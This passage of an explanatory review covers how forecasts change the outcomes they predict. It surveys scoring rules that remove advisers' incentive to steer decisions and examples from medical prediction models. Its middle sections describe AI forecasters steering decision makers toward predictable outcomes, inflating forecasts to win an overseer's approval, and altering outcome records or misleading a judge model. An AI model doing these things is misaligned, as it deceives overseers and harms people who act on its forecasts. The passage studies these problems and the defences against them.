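Consulting several advisers doesn't by itself remove the incentive to steer. Chen and colleagues describe a market in which each adviser revises the current forecasts and is paid for the improvement. The current forecasts give solar energy a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind energy a 40% chance. The last adviser agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only one third. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the forecast for wind. If she reports one third for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which she thinks is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

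Hudson proposes rewarding each adviser with its own accuracy score minus its rival's. With more than two advisers, the decision maker subtracts the average score of the others. The rewards always sum to zero, so one adviser can gain only if another loses. If both advisers forecast honestly, moving a patient from the 70% treatment to the 5% treatment lowers each adviser's expected Brier loss by 0.1625. The difference between their scores doesn't change, so neither gains from the move.

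To handle disagreement between advisers, the decision maker in the main version of the proposal counts only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action for which that forecast is best. The proof concerns an equilibrium, a set of forecasts that no adviser can gain by changing alone. Each adviser can guarantee a score of zero by copying its rival, so in equilibrium both must expect exactly zero. The rest of the proof shows that any lie that matters would give the rival a chance to score higher.

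Suppose one adviser claims the 5% treatment works 80% of the time, so the doctor uses it. The rival can give the true figure without changing the doctor's choice, because only the more favourable forecast counts. The rival's expected gain is the squared error of the lie, 0.75² or about 0.56. Now suppose an adviser claims the 70% treatment works only 4% of the time. If the rival states 70%, the doctor uses that treatment and the rival's expected gain is 0.66² or about 0.44. Neither lie can be part of an equilibrium, so the doctor uses the 70% treatment and both advisers forecast it honestly.

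Hudson's example is an intensive care unit deciding whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% risk of death without it and a 20% risk with it. A single adviser scored on accuracy does best by claiming that extra care raises the risk above 90%. The unit then withholds the care, and most of the patients die, as predicted. A second adviser scored relative to the first would do better by reporting the true figure of 20%.

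This repair keeps the scoring rule symmetric, which is impossible with a single adviser when the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that produces the same incentives must have this zero-sum form, apart from an added term that depends only on the other advisers' forecasts. Hudson concludes that these incentives are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

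The proofs assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that two advisers both know the better treatment works 70% of the time, but one sincerely believes that the worse treatment works 80% of the time, when it actually works 5% of the time. The doctor counts only the most favourable forecasts, so the patients get the worse treatment and the better-informed adviser earns 0.56.

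If both advisers were honest, averaging their forecasts would give 70% and 42.5%, and the doctor would choose the better treatment. But averaging lets the better-informed adviser gain by lying. If it says that the 70% treatment works only 10% of the time, the average for that treatment falls to 40%. The doctor switches to the 5% treatment, and the adviser again earns 0.56 from its rival's mistake. As in the energy market, an adviser can profit by steering the decision towards whatever it understands better than others. Hudson considers unequal knowledge less of a concern when both forecasts come from the same AI model. Hudson has tested the method in a small simulation but leaves the general case to future work.

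Competition gives advisers only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that the decision maker doesn't take. A small amount of random choice can strengthen that incentive. Hudson improves on Chen and colleagues by showing that, with two or more advisers, the decision maker can limit the random choice to actions they would be willing to take if they knew the true probabilities. A hospital could alternate between two good treatments without using the 5% treatment.

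The list of actions must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so an adviser can still influence the outcome through the choice of dish. The same could happen if a doctor asked about drugs but not doses. A longer list need not require many more comparisons. If the decision maker repeatedly splits the list in two, the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

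### Scoring only the avoidable error

Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier loss of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome once people have acted on the forecast. Advisers steer people's actions to reduce this loss. Boeken and colleagues propose removing this term from the score, leaving only the squared gap between the forecast and p.

Nobody can observe this gap in a single case, but it can be estimated from several. Suppose n patients receive a treatment after a forecast f, and a fraction r of them recover. The estimate of the squared gap is

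(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in the recovery rate. If two patients each have an honest recovery forecast of 70%, there is a 49% chance that both recover, a 42% chance that one does and a 9% chance that neither does. The estimates in these cases are 0.09, −0.21 and 0.49, and their weighted average is zero. An honest forecast for the 5% treatment also averages zero, so the adviser no longer gains from that treatment's predictability.

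The method also works for single forecasts that change their own outcome. In the earlier example, stating 100% raised the true chance to 85%, so that forecast has a squared gap of 0.0225. The honest forecast of 70% has a gap of zero and now scores better.

But this reward gives the adviser no reason to prefer the better treatment. If it falsely forecasts 4% for the 70% treatment and honestly forecasts 5% for the other, the doctor uses the worse treatment and the adviser's expected gap is still zero, the same as if it had been honest about both. The bank example has the same problem, since every honest forecast there now earns the same score. A lie about the unused treatment lowers the adviser's expected reward only if some patients receive that treatment, which brings back the problem with random choice.

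The method needs at least two comparable cases for every action it scores. A hospital that treats hundreds of similar patients can meet this requirement, but a company considering a single merger cannot. Having few cases makes the score very noisy, though it doesn't change the average incentive.

### Advisers with a stake of their own

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considers an adviser who cares about which action the decision maker takes, not only about its reward. For example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or hire a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small kickback if the mayor hires the hall.

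Boutilier's solution is to pay the adviser an ordinary proper score minus the value of the adviser's stake in the chosen action. Suppose the true chance of rain is 40%, the mayor hires the hall if the forecast is at least 50%, and the adviser's kickback for the hire is worth 0.2 on the scale of the Brier score. If the Brier score is negated so that higher is better, an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.24. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of −0.25, but the kickback raises the adviser's total to −0.05. If the mayor deducts 0.2 whenever she hires the hall, that total falls back to −0.25, and the adviser does better by forecasting 40%.

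The decision maker has to know the size of the adviser's stake. If each possible stake is known to within a range of width δ, the adviser can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the decision maker always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. The harm is also limited, because small lies change the decision only when the true forecast is near the point where the decision maker is indifferent. An adviser with a large stake may refuse to take part unless the payment is generous. Boutilier therefore recommends choosing advisers whose interests are small or similar to the decision maker's.

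His model covers only events that the decision doesn't affect, such as the weather. For the two treatments, the deduction has to be combined with a reward that already prevents steering. Suppose the adviser gets a commission worth 0.5 whenever the doctor uses the 5% treatment. Under the share formula, the adviser then earns about 0.50 from that treatment and 0.245 from the better one. Deducting 0.5 whenever the doctor uses the 5% treatment makes the better one more profitable again.

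Sometimes the decision maker cannot pay compensation. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an AI agent that forecasts whether an action will succeed and benefits if an overseer lets it take that action. They show that the overseer can still approve the right actions by raising the forecast required for approval. Suppose an action is worth approving if its chance of success is at least 50%, and approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the Brier scale. The overseer should then require a forecast of 70%. An agent whose true chance is 50% would lose 0.2² = 0.04 on average by claiming 70%, which is exactly what approval is worth. An agent with a 60% chance would lose less than that, so it will exaggerate and get approval. An agent with a 45% chance would lose more, so it will not exaggerate.

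The agent inflates its forecasts, but the overseer makes the same decisions it would make with honest ones. This works only if the overseer knows how much the agent values approval and that value is not too large. In this example it can be at most 0.5² = 0.25, which is what an agent with a 50% chance of success would lose by claiming certainty. In the model, the agent is also penalized for inaccurate forecasts when the overseer refuses permission, which is difficult if nobody learns whether the action would have succeeded.

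### Keeping the adviser away from the record

All these rewards depend on an accurate record of what happened. *Beyond Self-Resolution* adds the condition that an adviser may influence the decision but not the judgment used to score it. An AI system might break this condition if it writes the patient notes that someone later uses to judge whether the treatment worked. A language model that grades the result may also favour text it recognises as its own.

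Suppose an adviser paid in shares recommends the 5% treatment and can get 80% of patients recorded as recovered. Its expected reward is 0.8²/2 = 0.32, compared with 0.245 for honestly recommending the better treatment. Higher payments can outweigh an outside interest such as a commission, because the commission stays the same size, but they don't make manipulation less attractive, because they raise both rewards in proportion. If the decision maker triples the payments, the rewards become 0.96 and 0.735. *Beyond Self-Resolution* therefore recommends scoring advisers on evidence that they cannot influence, such as hidden tests or later audits.

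### What each reward requires

The table compares the rewards for a decision maker who wants the best action taken, assuming that the adviser cannot alter the record.

| Reward | What the decision maker needs | Is the best action taken? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the result | A utility for the outcome that occurs, on a scale where expected utilities are positive | Yes | Encourages honesty only about expected utility |
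| Share plus accuracy bonus | The same, plus a known minimum gap between actions | Yes, if the gap is real | The bonus is tiny when actions are close |
| Random choice with weighted scores | A known, positive probability for every action | Only most of the time | Bad actions must sometimes be taken |
| Advisers scored against each other | At least two advisers with the same knowledge | Yes, in equilibrium | Better-informed advisers may steer |
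| Estimated gap | At least two comparable cases for each action scored | Not necessarily | The adviser has no reason to prefer the best action |
| Compensation for a stake | The value of the stake, and an event that the decision doesn't affect | Yes | Errors about the stake leave room for lies |

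## When would a trained model act on this incentive?

A scoring formula can favour steering even if no model trained with it learns to steer. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three cases. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the model's score. It is revealed if the training method would lead a capable enough model to learn the behaviour. The model pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a model could improve its test score by memorising the answers, but it cannot learn to do so if its developers keep the test out of training.

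In Hudson's intensive care example, the best-scoring forecast can differ from the one ordinary training produces. Suppose the extra care lowers the patients' risk of death from 90% to 20%, but the hospital gives it only if their forecast risk is above 70%. No forecast can then be right, because a forecast of 70% or less leads to a 90% risk and a higher one leads to a 20% risk. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected Brier loss, 0.13, but it denies these patients the extra care. Any forecast above 70% has an expected loss of more than 0.41.

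Ordinary training would not settle on that forecast, because gradient descent nudges each forecast towards the observed result. While the forecast is low, most patients die, which pushes it above 70%. The hospital then provides extra care, most patients survive and the forecast falls again. If the nudges are small, the forecast hovers around 70%. The upward and downward nudges balance only when the death rate matches the forecast, so about 70% of patients die, compared with 90% under the best-scoring forecast.

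### Three ways to train a forecaster

The simplest way to train a forecasting model is to fit it to past data. Developers give the model information from before an event and adjust it so that its forecast is closer to what happened. The event is already over, so the forecast cannot have changed it.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If developers train the model on questions whose outcomes they already know, every forecast for a question is scored against the same outcome, so the model can improve its score only by forecasting better.

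Developers could also reward a model according to live outcomes, after people have acted on its advice. A forecast can earn a better score by changing what happens only under this kind of reward. Even then, the result depends on the training method. In an earlier example, the true chance of an event was 35% plus half the probability the forecaster stated.

| Forecast | True chance after the forecast | Expected Brier loss |
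|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 65% | 0.23 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 85% | 77.5% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 85% | 0.15 |

Suppose the developers publish a forecast of 50%, observe that the event happens 60% of the time and retrain the model to say 60%. Further rounds give 65% and 67.5%, and the forecast approaches 70%, where it matches how often the event happens. Retraining treats each set of outcomes as fixed, so it doesn't reward the model for changing them. But if the developers try out different forecasts and reinforce those with the best scores, the model learns to forecast 100%, because the loss keeps falling as the forecast rises.

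A forecast is performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it brings about, with those outcomes treated as fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that aiming for stability encourages honest forecasts, unlike aiming for the best score.

### How developers train language models to forecast

Much recent work on language-model forecasters uses reinforcement learning on resolved questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date and made eight forecasts per question. A separate system determined each outcome from later news without seeing the forecasts.

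Researchers trained five versions of the model, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule as its reward. On 965 new questions, all five had better Brier scores than the original model, which scored 0.186. The versions trained with the Brier and log scores both scored about 0.165, and the worst of the five scored 0.173. The Brier version had the best AUC. The log version was the best calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.057 for the Brier version.

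These differences are too small to settle which reward is better, especially because the main comparison trained each version only once. When the researchers repeated the Brier and log training with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance varied from run to run. The kind of error differed more consistently, with the Brier version making better use of relevant information and the log version's forecasts varying less at random. Turtel and colleagues suggest that low random variation matters more when someone acts on a single forecast, since averaging several forecasts would remove much of the variation.

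Other developers train models to find their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), a model practised on 2,113 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. It chose what to search for and read, with filters meant to block anything published after the cutoff. Training with a Brier reward cut its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128, and it also learned to search less. In *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, most of them on several dates. Its Brier score, which here adds up the errors for every possible outcome, improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on new events.

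Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used about 52,000 questions generated from news articles. Their model had to name an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and state its probability of being right. Rewarding only correct answers hurt calibration, while rewarding only the Brier score made the model explore less on hard questions. Under their version of the Brier score, an honest forecaster's expected score is the square of its chance of being right, so finding an answer with a 10% chance of being right adds only 0.01 compared with having no idea. The researchers combined the two rewards.

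### Overconfidence without steering

A model can learn to state extreme probabilities for reasons unrelated to influence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) traced one cause to how GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, normalizes rewards. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

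Dividing by the standard deviation causes the problem. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model produces one forecast of 80% and one of 90%. The 90% forecast's Brier score is better by 0.03 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it doesn't, so the 80% forecast is better by 0.03 on average. But in a group of two, the division turns any gap into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. Training therefore favours the 90% forecast, because it is better 70% of the time.

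Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities. GRPO pushed forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed, and produced a calibration error of 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002. They then trained a language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The model's yes/no predictions were right 67% of the time with the division and 68% without it, so the problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

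Ye and colleagues found that the same division made forecasts too extreme on real events. They also showed that, in theory, the division can flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes. They leave it out, as do the teams led by Turtel and Chandak. Anyone who suspects a model of steering because it states extreme probabilities would first need to rule out the division as the cause.

### Do these questions leave room for influence?

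The forecasts in these projects cannot change the events they predict. A model that chooses its own searches can change only what it knows. In analyzing the reward, Ye and colleagues explicitly assume that the outcome is independent of the model's report, given the available evidence.

The training method used by Chandak and colleagues gives the forecaster a small opportunity of another kind. A second language model judges whether the forecaster's answer matches the true one, so the forecaster could in principle gain by wording an answer to mislead the judge, although in manual checks the judge was right in at least 95% of cases. Misleading the judge would corrupt the record of the outcome without affecting the event.

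Training on live outcomes would leave much more room for influence, but how much would depend on how developers compare the forecasts. Suppose they publish one of eight forecasts and score all eight on the resulting outcome. A more predictable outcome then tends to raise all eight scores, so subtracting their average removes most of the gain from steering, as in Hudson's zero-sum rule. If each forecast goes to a different user and the developers score it on that user's outcome, the gain remains.

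### How steering could still arise

Hudson lists four ways in which a model might learn to steer even if its developers never intended it:

- The model searches through possible forecasts and picks the one it expects to score best.
- Developers or market competition select whole models by their results, which can favour models that influence outcomes.
- A model trained only on past events behaves differently once it knows that it can affect the outcome.
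- Developers create powerful models by a method other than gradient-based training.

In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson considers a model that deliberately maximises accuracy to be the most likely and most dangerous cause of steering.

Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of selecting whole models. In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. The model can therefore make its later predictions more accurate by making a larger error now.

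Models trained only by gradient descent almost never made the false prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the models often learned to make the false prediction. Gradient descent did not reward models for making the larger error, but selection favoured models that had made their own later predictions easier.

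In another test, a model played a game against its own previous move and was supposed to maximise only its current reward. A selfish move added 0.5 to the current round's reward but reduced the next round's by 1, so the model should always have been selfish. But population-based training often produced cooperation. So did Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, without any selection between models. In three of five runs, the Q-learning model cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so Q-learning wrongly attributed the rewards from cooperating in the previous round to cooperating in the current one. Setting a model to maximise only its current reward is therefore not a reliable way to stop it from influencing the future.

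The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose readers became more interested in whatever it showed them and left if they were not interested. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed the readers' interests more. The researchers built the simulation so that these interests would change somewhat under any recommender. Population-based training added to the change only among models that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that tests on weak models may miss the problem.

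Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving models between copies of the simulation, so that if one model made its surroundings easier to predict, another model would benefit. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### What happens when a model is trained to steer?

Hudson built the incentive into training. The simulated decision maker had eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the outcome probabilities based on eight variables describing the context. The model forecast the results of every action, and the decision maker chose one at random, with better-looking actions more likely to be chosen. Only the forecast for the chosen action received a log score.

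Ordinary training would treat the decision maker's choice as fixed. Hudson ran the gradient through that choice, so each update to the model also reflected how a different forecast would change the decision.

| Training reward | Accuracy on chosen actions | Accuracy on all actions | Decision maker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log score | Rises the most | Rises, then falls sharply | Levels off early |
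| Zero-sum score | Rises | Rises | Keeps rising |

With the ordinary score, steering became worse as training continued. The less accurate the model's forecast for an action was, the more the model raised its score by steering the decision maker away from that action. Training therefore discouraged corrections that would have made the action look better.

A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the gradient that ran through the decision maker's choice reduced steering. Applying the zero-sum rule to the model and an identical copy of itself worked about equally well. The best method randomly switched off parts of the network to get two different forecasts from the same model, then scored them against each other. It reduced steering faster and further, and raised the decision maker's utility more. Hudson suspects this is because the decision maker tried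 a wider range of actions. The main results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score or first trained the models on past data.

These experiments show that a model can learn to steer the decision maker, who can end up worse off as a result. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training would produce such a model. Hudson's method requires a formula for how the decision maker reacts to each forecast, which developers seldom have for real people.

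### Is training on past events enough?

The argument against worrying is that training on past events never rewards a model for influencing an outcome. Models trained with plain gradient descent also passed Krueger and colleagues' tests, even though the tests made influence possible. A developer who never rewards or selects models based on live outcomes avoids the most direct ways of teaching them to steer those outcomes.

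The main concern is that testing a model on past events cannot show how it will behave once its forecasts influence people. One model might report its best estimate of the outcome, while another might report whichever forecast has the highest expected score. The two give the same forecasts when the outcome is fixed. If people act on the forecasts, the second model has an incentive to steer the outcome.

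In *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on such events can reliably produce the desired behaviour in the new setting. One proposed remedy is to add training examples in which the model could influence simple AI decision makers and reward it for not doing so. Hudson acknowledges that the model might learn to be honest only in those examples. This concern is reasonable for models that plan ahead, but it depends on what such models learn to aim for, which the forecasting experiments did not test.

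Developers might also reward influence while trying to improve accuracy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a field in which researchers look for algorithms that produce models that perform well on the data those models bring about. If developers judge such a model only by its accuracy, making people more predictable counts as an improvement.

A limited search found no documented case of a deployed model steering people towards an outcome because it was easier to predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that firms with enough reach can use predictive models to steer people towards profitable outcomes, but the aim there is profit rather than accuracy. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that steering doesn't happen, because a model that steers can look like an excellent forecaster. In Hudson's first experiment, the steering model improved the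 most on the actions the decision maker chose. Its errors showed up only when Hudson checked the forecasts for all eight actions, which was possible because the simulation supplied the true probabilities.

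## Why can an honest and accurate forecast still point to the wrong action?

A forecaster with no motive to steer a decision can still mislead the person making it. Developers usually fit medical risk models to the records of past patients, whose doctors were already choosing their treatments. Such a model forecasts what will happen to a patient if doctors keep treating people as they did before. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what will happen with it and without it. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the forecasts assume treatment decisions stay the same, although hospitals adopt the models to change those decisions.

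### Treating the wrong half of the patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre decides to treat only the patients likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are worth bearing for them. To identify these patients, it builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate before treatment. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones.

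The survival rates below are invented, and each group makes up half of the patients.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Gain from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Slow-growing | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

The model forecasts survival of 40% for one group and 62% for the other, which is exactly right if all patients receive radiotherapy. When the centre treats only the group with the better forecast, survival in the other group, whose tumours are fast-growing, falls by 20 percentage points, and overall survival falls from 51% to 41%. Treating only the patients with fast-growing tumours would have avoided as many treatments and kept overall survival at 50%.

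The model's discrimination improves after the harmful change. With only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of non-survivors who had the worse one. Before the change, these shares are 62 out of 102 and 60 out of 98, so the AUC is 0.61. Afterwards they are 62 out of 82 and 80 out of 118, and the AUC is 0.72. If the centre had treated only the fast-growing tumours, the AUC would have been 0.60. A centre that chose its policy by AUC would therefore choose the one under which more patients die.

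Doctors do use forecasts this way. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The radiotherapy example shows that a score's accuracy isn't enough to determine whether this practice is right, but it doesn't show that the practice is a mistake.

### When a rising AUC is bad news

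Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call a forecast self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, which is narrower than the usual meaning. They call it harmful if acting on it gives some group of patients worse outcomes than before.

The proofs cover a simple setting with one treatment, where patients differ in one feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. The past policy treated everyone or no one, while the new policy treats only the group with the higher forecast probability of the outcome. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if that group's results move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer.

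Suppose everyone used to get a treatment, but doctors now reserve it for patients with a good forecast. If the treatment helps patients with good and poor forecasts, even equally, the AUC will not reveal the harm to those who no longer get it. The AUC will also not reveal the harm if doctors start giving a previously unused treatment only to high-risk patients and it makes them worse. This second case is less likely, since regulators usually approve treatments only after trials show an average benefit, but a treatment that helps on average can still hurt a subgroup. Neither case depends on the model's accuracy on past data, so a very accurate model offers no more protection than a mediocre one.

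Someone who knows the past policy can work out what a change in the AUC means:

| New policy | Past policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

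The researchers also simulated a wide range of treatment effects and group differences, focusing on treatments that help on average, and calculated the AUC before and after the change. Some harmful policies still raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between the two groups. This also happened with treatments that helped one group and hurt the other. The simulations show that the problem can arise with ordinary values, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals.

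"Harm" here refers only to the outcome in the forecast. A patient who loses radiotherapy also avoids its side effects, and some patients might prefer that. The table also depends heavily on the simple setting. Real models use many features, and past doctors usually treated some patients and not others, so several groups may gain or lose treatment at once, and a change in the AUC doesn't have a single explanation. The researchers suggest using the table to review a model that a hospital adopted without proper testing, and advise against relying on it to evaluate new ones.

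### A model that stays calibrated has changed nothing

Calibration behaves differently from the AUC. In the same simple setting, a group's new survival rate equals its old rate plus

(change in the share treated) × (effect of the treatment).

A model calibrated on past patients forecasts the outcome rate under the treatments those patients received. It stays calibrated only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment didn't change or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. So a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments has had no effect on the outcome.

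In the radiotherapy example, the model forecasts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients now survive. A calibration check would reveal the gap, but the centre might conclude that the model is out of date and retrain it. The new model would correctly forecast 20%, which would seem an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. After retraining, the model gives such patients a 0% chance. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out whether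 it could now save them.

Successful models can look like failures for the same reason. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure stays up, and the model appears to have exaggerated the risk. In an invented example, half of the patients have a 60% risk and the other half 20%. If treatment halves the risk in the first group, the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.57. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then abandon a model that was helping its patients.

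Monitoring patients' outcomes is more informative, but other changes in care can affect a before-and-after comparison. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues therefore prefer a trial that randomly chooses which groups of doctors get the model.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to forecast which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) how one system produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Treating them as outpatients because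 of their low risk would have taken away the care that made the risk low.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. The researchers still decided the networks were too dangerous to use on patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but couldn't see what similar errors the networks might contain. The logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix it by changing one weight.

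Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to 14,199 patients from the project. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and did the same for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem, because those patients received the same care. Correcting the model could even lower its measured accuracy.

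Whether such a model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the uncorrected model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer mostly needs to know what will happen under usual care, and the model forecasts that well.

### Deaths that confirm the prognosis

If a hospital had sent its asthma patients home, more of them would have died than the model forecast, and someone might have noticed. A wrong forecast is much harder to notice when doctors withdraw life support after a poor prognosis. Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If tests suggest severe brain damage, doctors and family may decide to stop treatment, and the patient dies whether or not the prognosis was right.

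Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, accept that stopping treatment can be a very reasonable decision, but they worry that doctors cannot learn from it, because the records show the same result for patients who would have had a poor outcome anyway and patients who might have recovered. A mistaken prognosis can also affect how new tests are judged. Suppose an older test wrongly gives a patient a poor prognosis and doctors withdraw life support. If a new test under evaluation makes the same mistake, the patient's death counts as evidence that the new test works. Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding the new test's results from the treating doctors, but only 9 of 73 studies in one review reported doing so.

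In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many of 1,431 cardiac arrest patients who died at one American centre might have recovered. The patients had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Groups of three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

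| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert agreed | All the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
| At least 5% | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| At least 10% | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study suggests that some patients lost a real chance of recovery, but that the chance was usually small, with a median estimate below 1%. The estimates are also opinions about an outcome nobody observed, from experts who knew that the patients had died.

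Better evidence comes from patients whose life support continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome a year later. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. In the first week, 5 of 29 patients who later did well had lost certain eye reflexes. But no patient with two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

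This result is reassuring only about decisions based on several tests. Only 33 patients did well, so the study could easily have missed a false-alarm rate of a few percent. It also left out patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment early. The researchers looked at the test results of 39 of these patients and found them similar to or worse than those of the included patients who did badly. That makes it less likely, though still possible, that many of the excluded patients would have recovered.

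### Three shortcuts that don't work

Taking into account who received treatment in the past may not solve the problem. In *The risks of risk assessment*, Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) examine three common ways developers do this and explain why each can fail.

A developer can include treatment as one of a model's inputs, as the New Zealand model PREDICT does for blood pressure drugs. For one example patient, a woman who smokes and takes the drugs, PREDICT forecasts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Entering that she doesn't take them lowers the forecast to 8%. This doesn't mean that stopping would reduce her risk, because people who take these drugs have often had high blood pressure for years, and the model doesn't include that history.

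Adding more inputs can create new errors. A British model based on more than 17 million adults associated smoking with a lower risk of death from Covid-19. The model also included lung disease, which smoking can cause, so part of the harm from smoking appeared as an effect of lung disease. Its developers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but some policymakers concluded that smoking was protective. France almost excluded smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

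Developers may instead use data from only treated or only untreated patients. In a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO patients, every study included only people who had received ECMO, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model might forecast survival with ECMO, but it has no data on survival without it. Baumbach, Hötzendorfer and Baumbach (2025), in *To Implement or Not to Implement?*, face a similar difficulty when they consider letting some patients skip exercise therapy based on a model that forecasts how much their knee pain will improve after it. In an illustration with assumed numbers, 40 of every 1,000 patients would lose a treatment that would have helped them, although the tool would do more good than harm overall.

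The third option is to ignore treatment, but then patients who start treatment after the forecast can make the untreated risk look lower than it is. For example, QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, may rate someone as low-risk because similar people in its data later started taking statins.

### Forecasts under intervention

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend forecasts under intervention, which estimate a patient's outcome if the doctor takes a given action. A patient's forecasts under surgery and under radiotherapy together make up a conditional forecast, and the difference between them is the estimated treatment effect.

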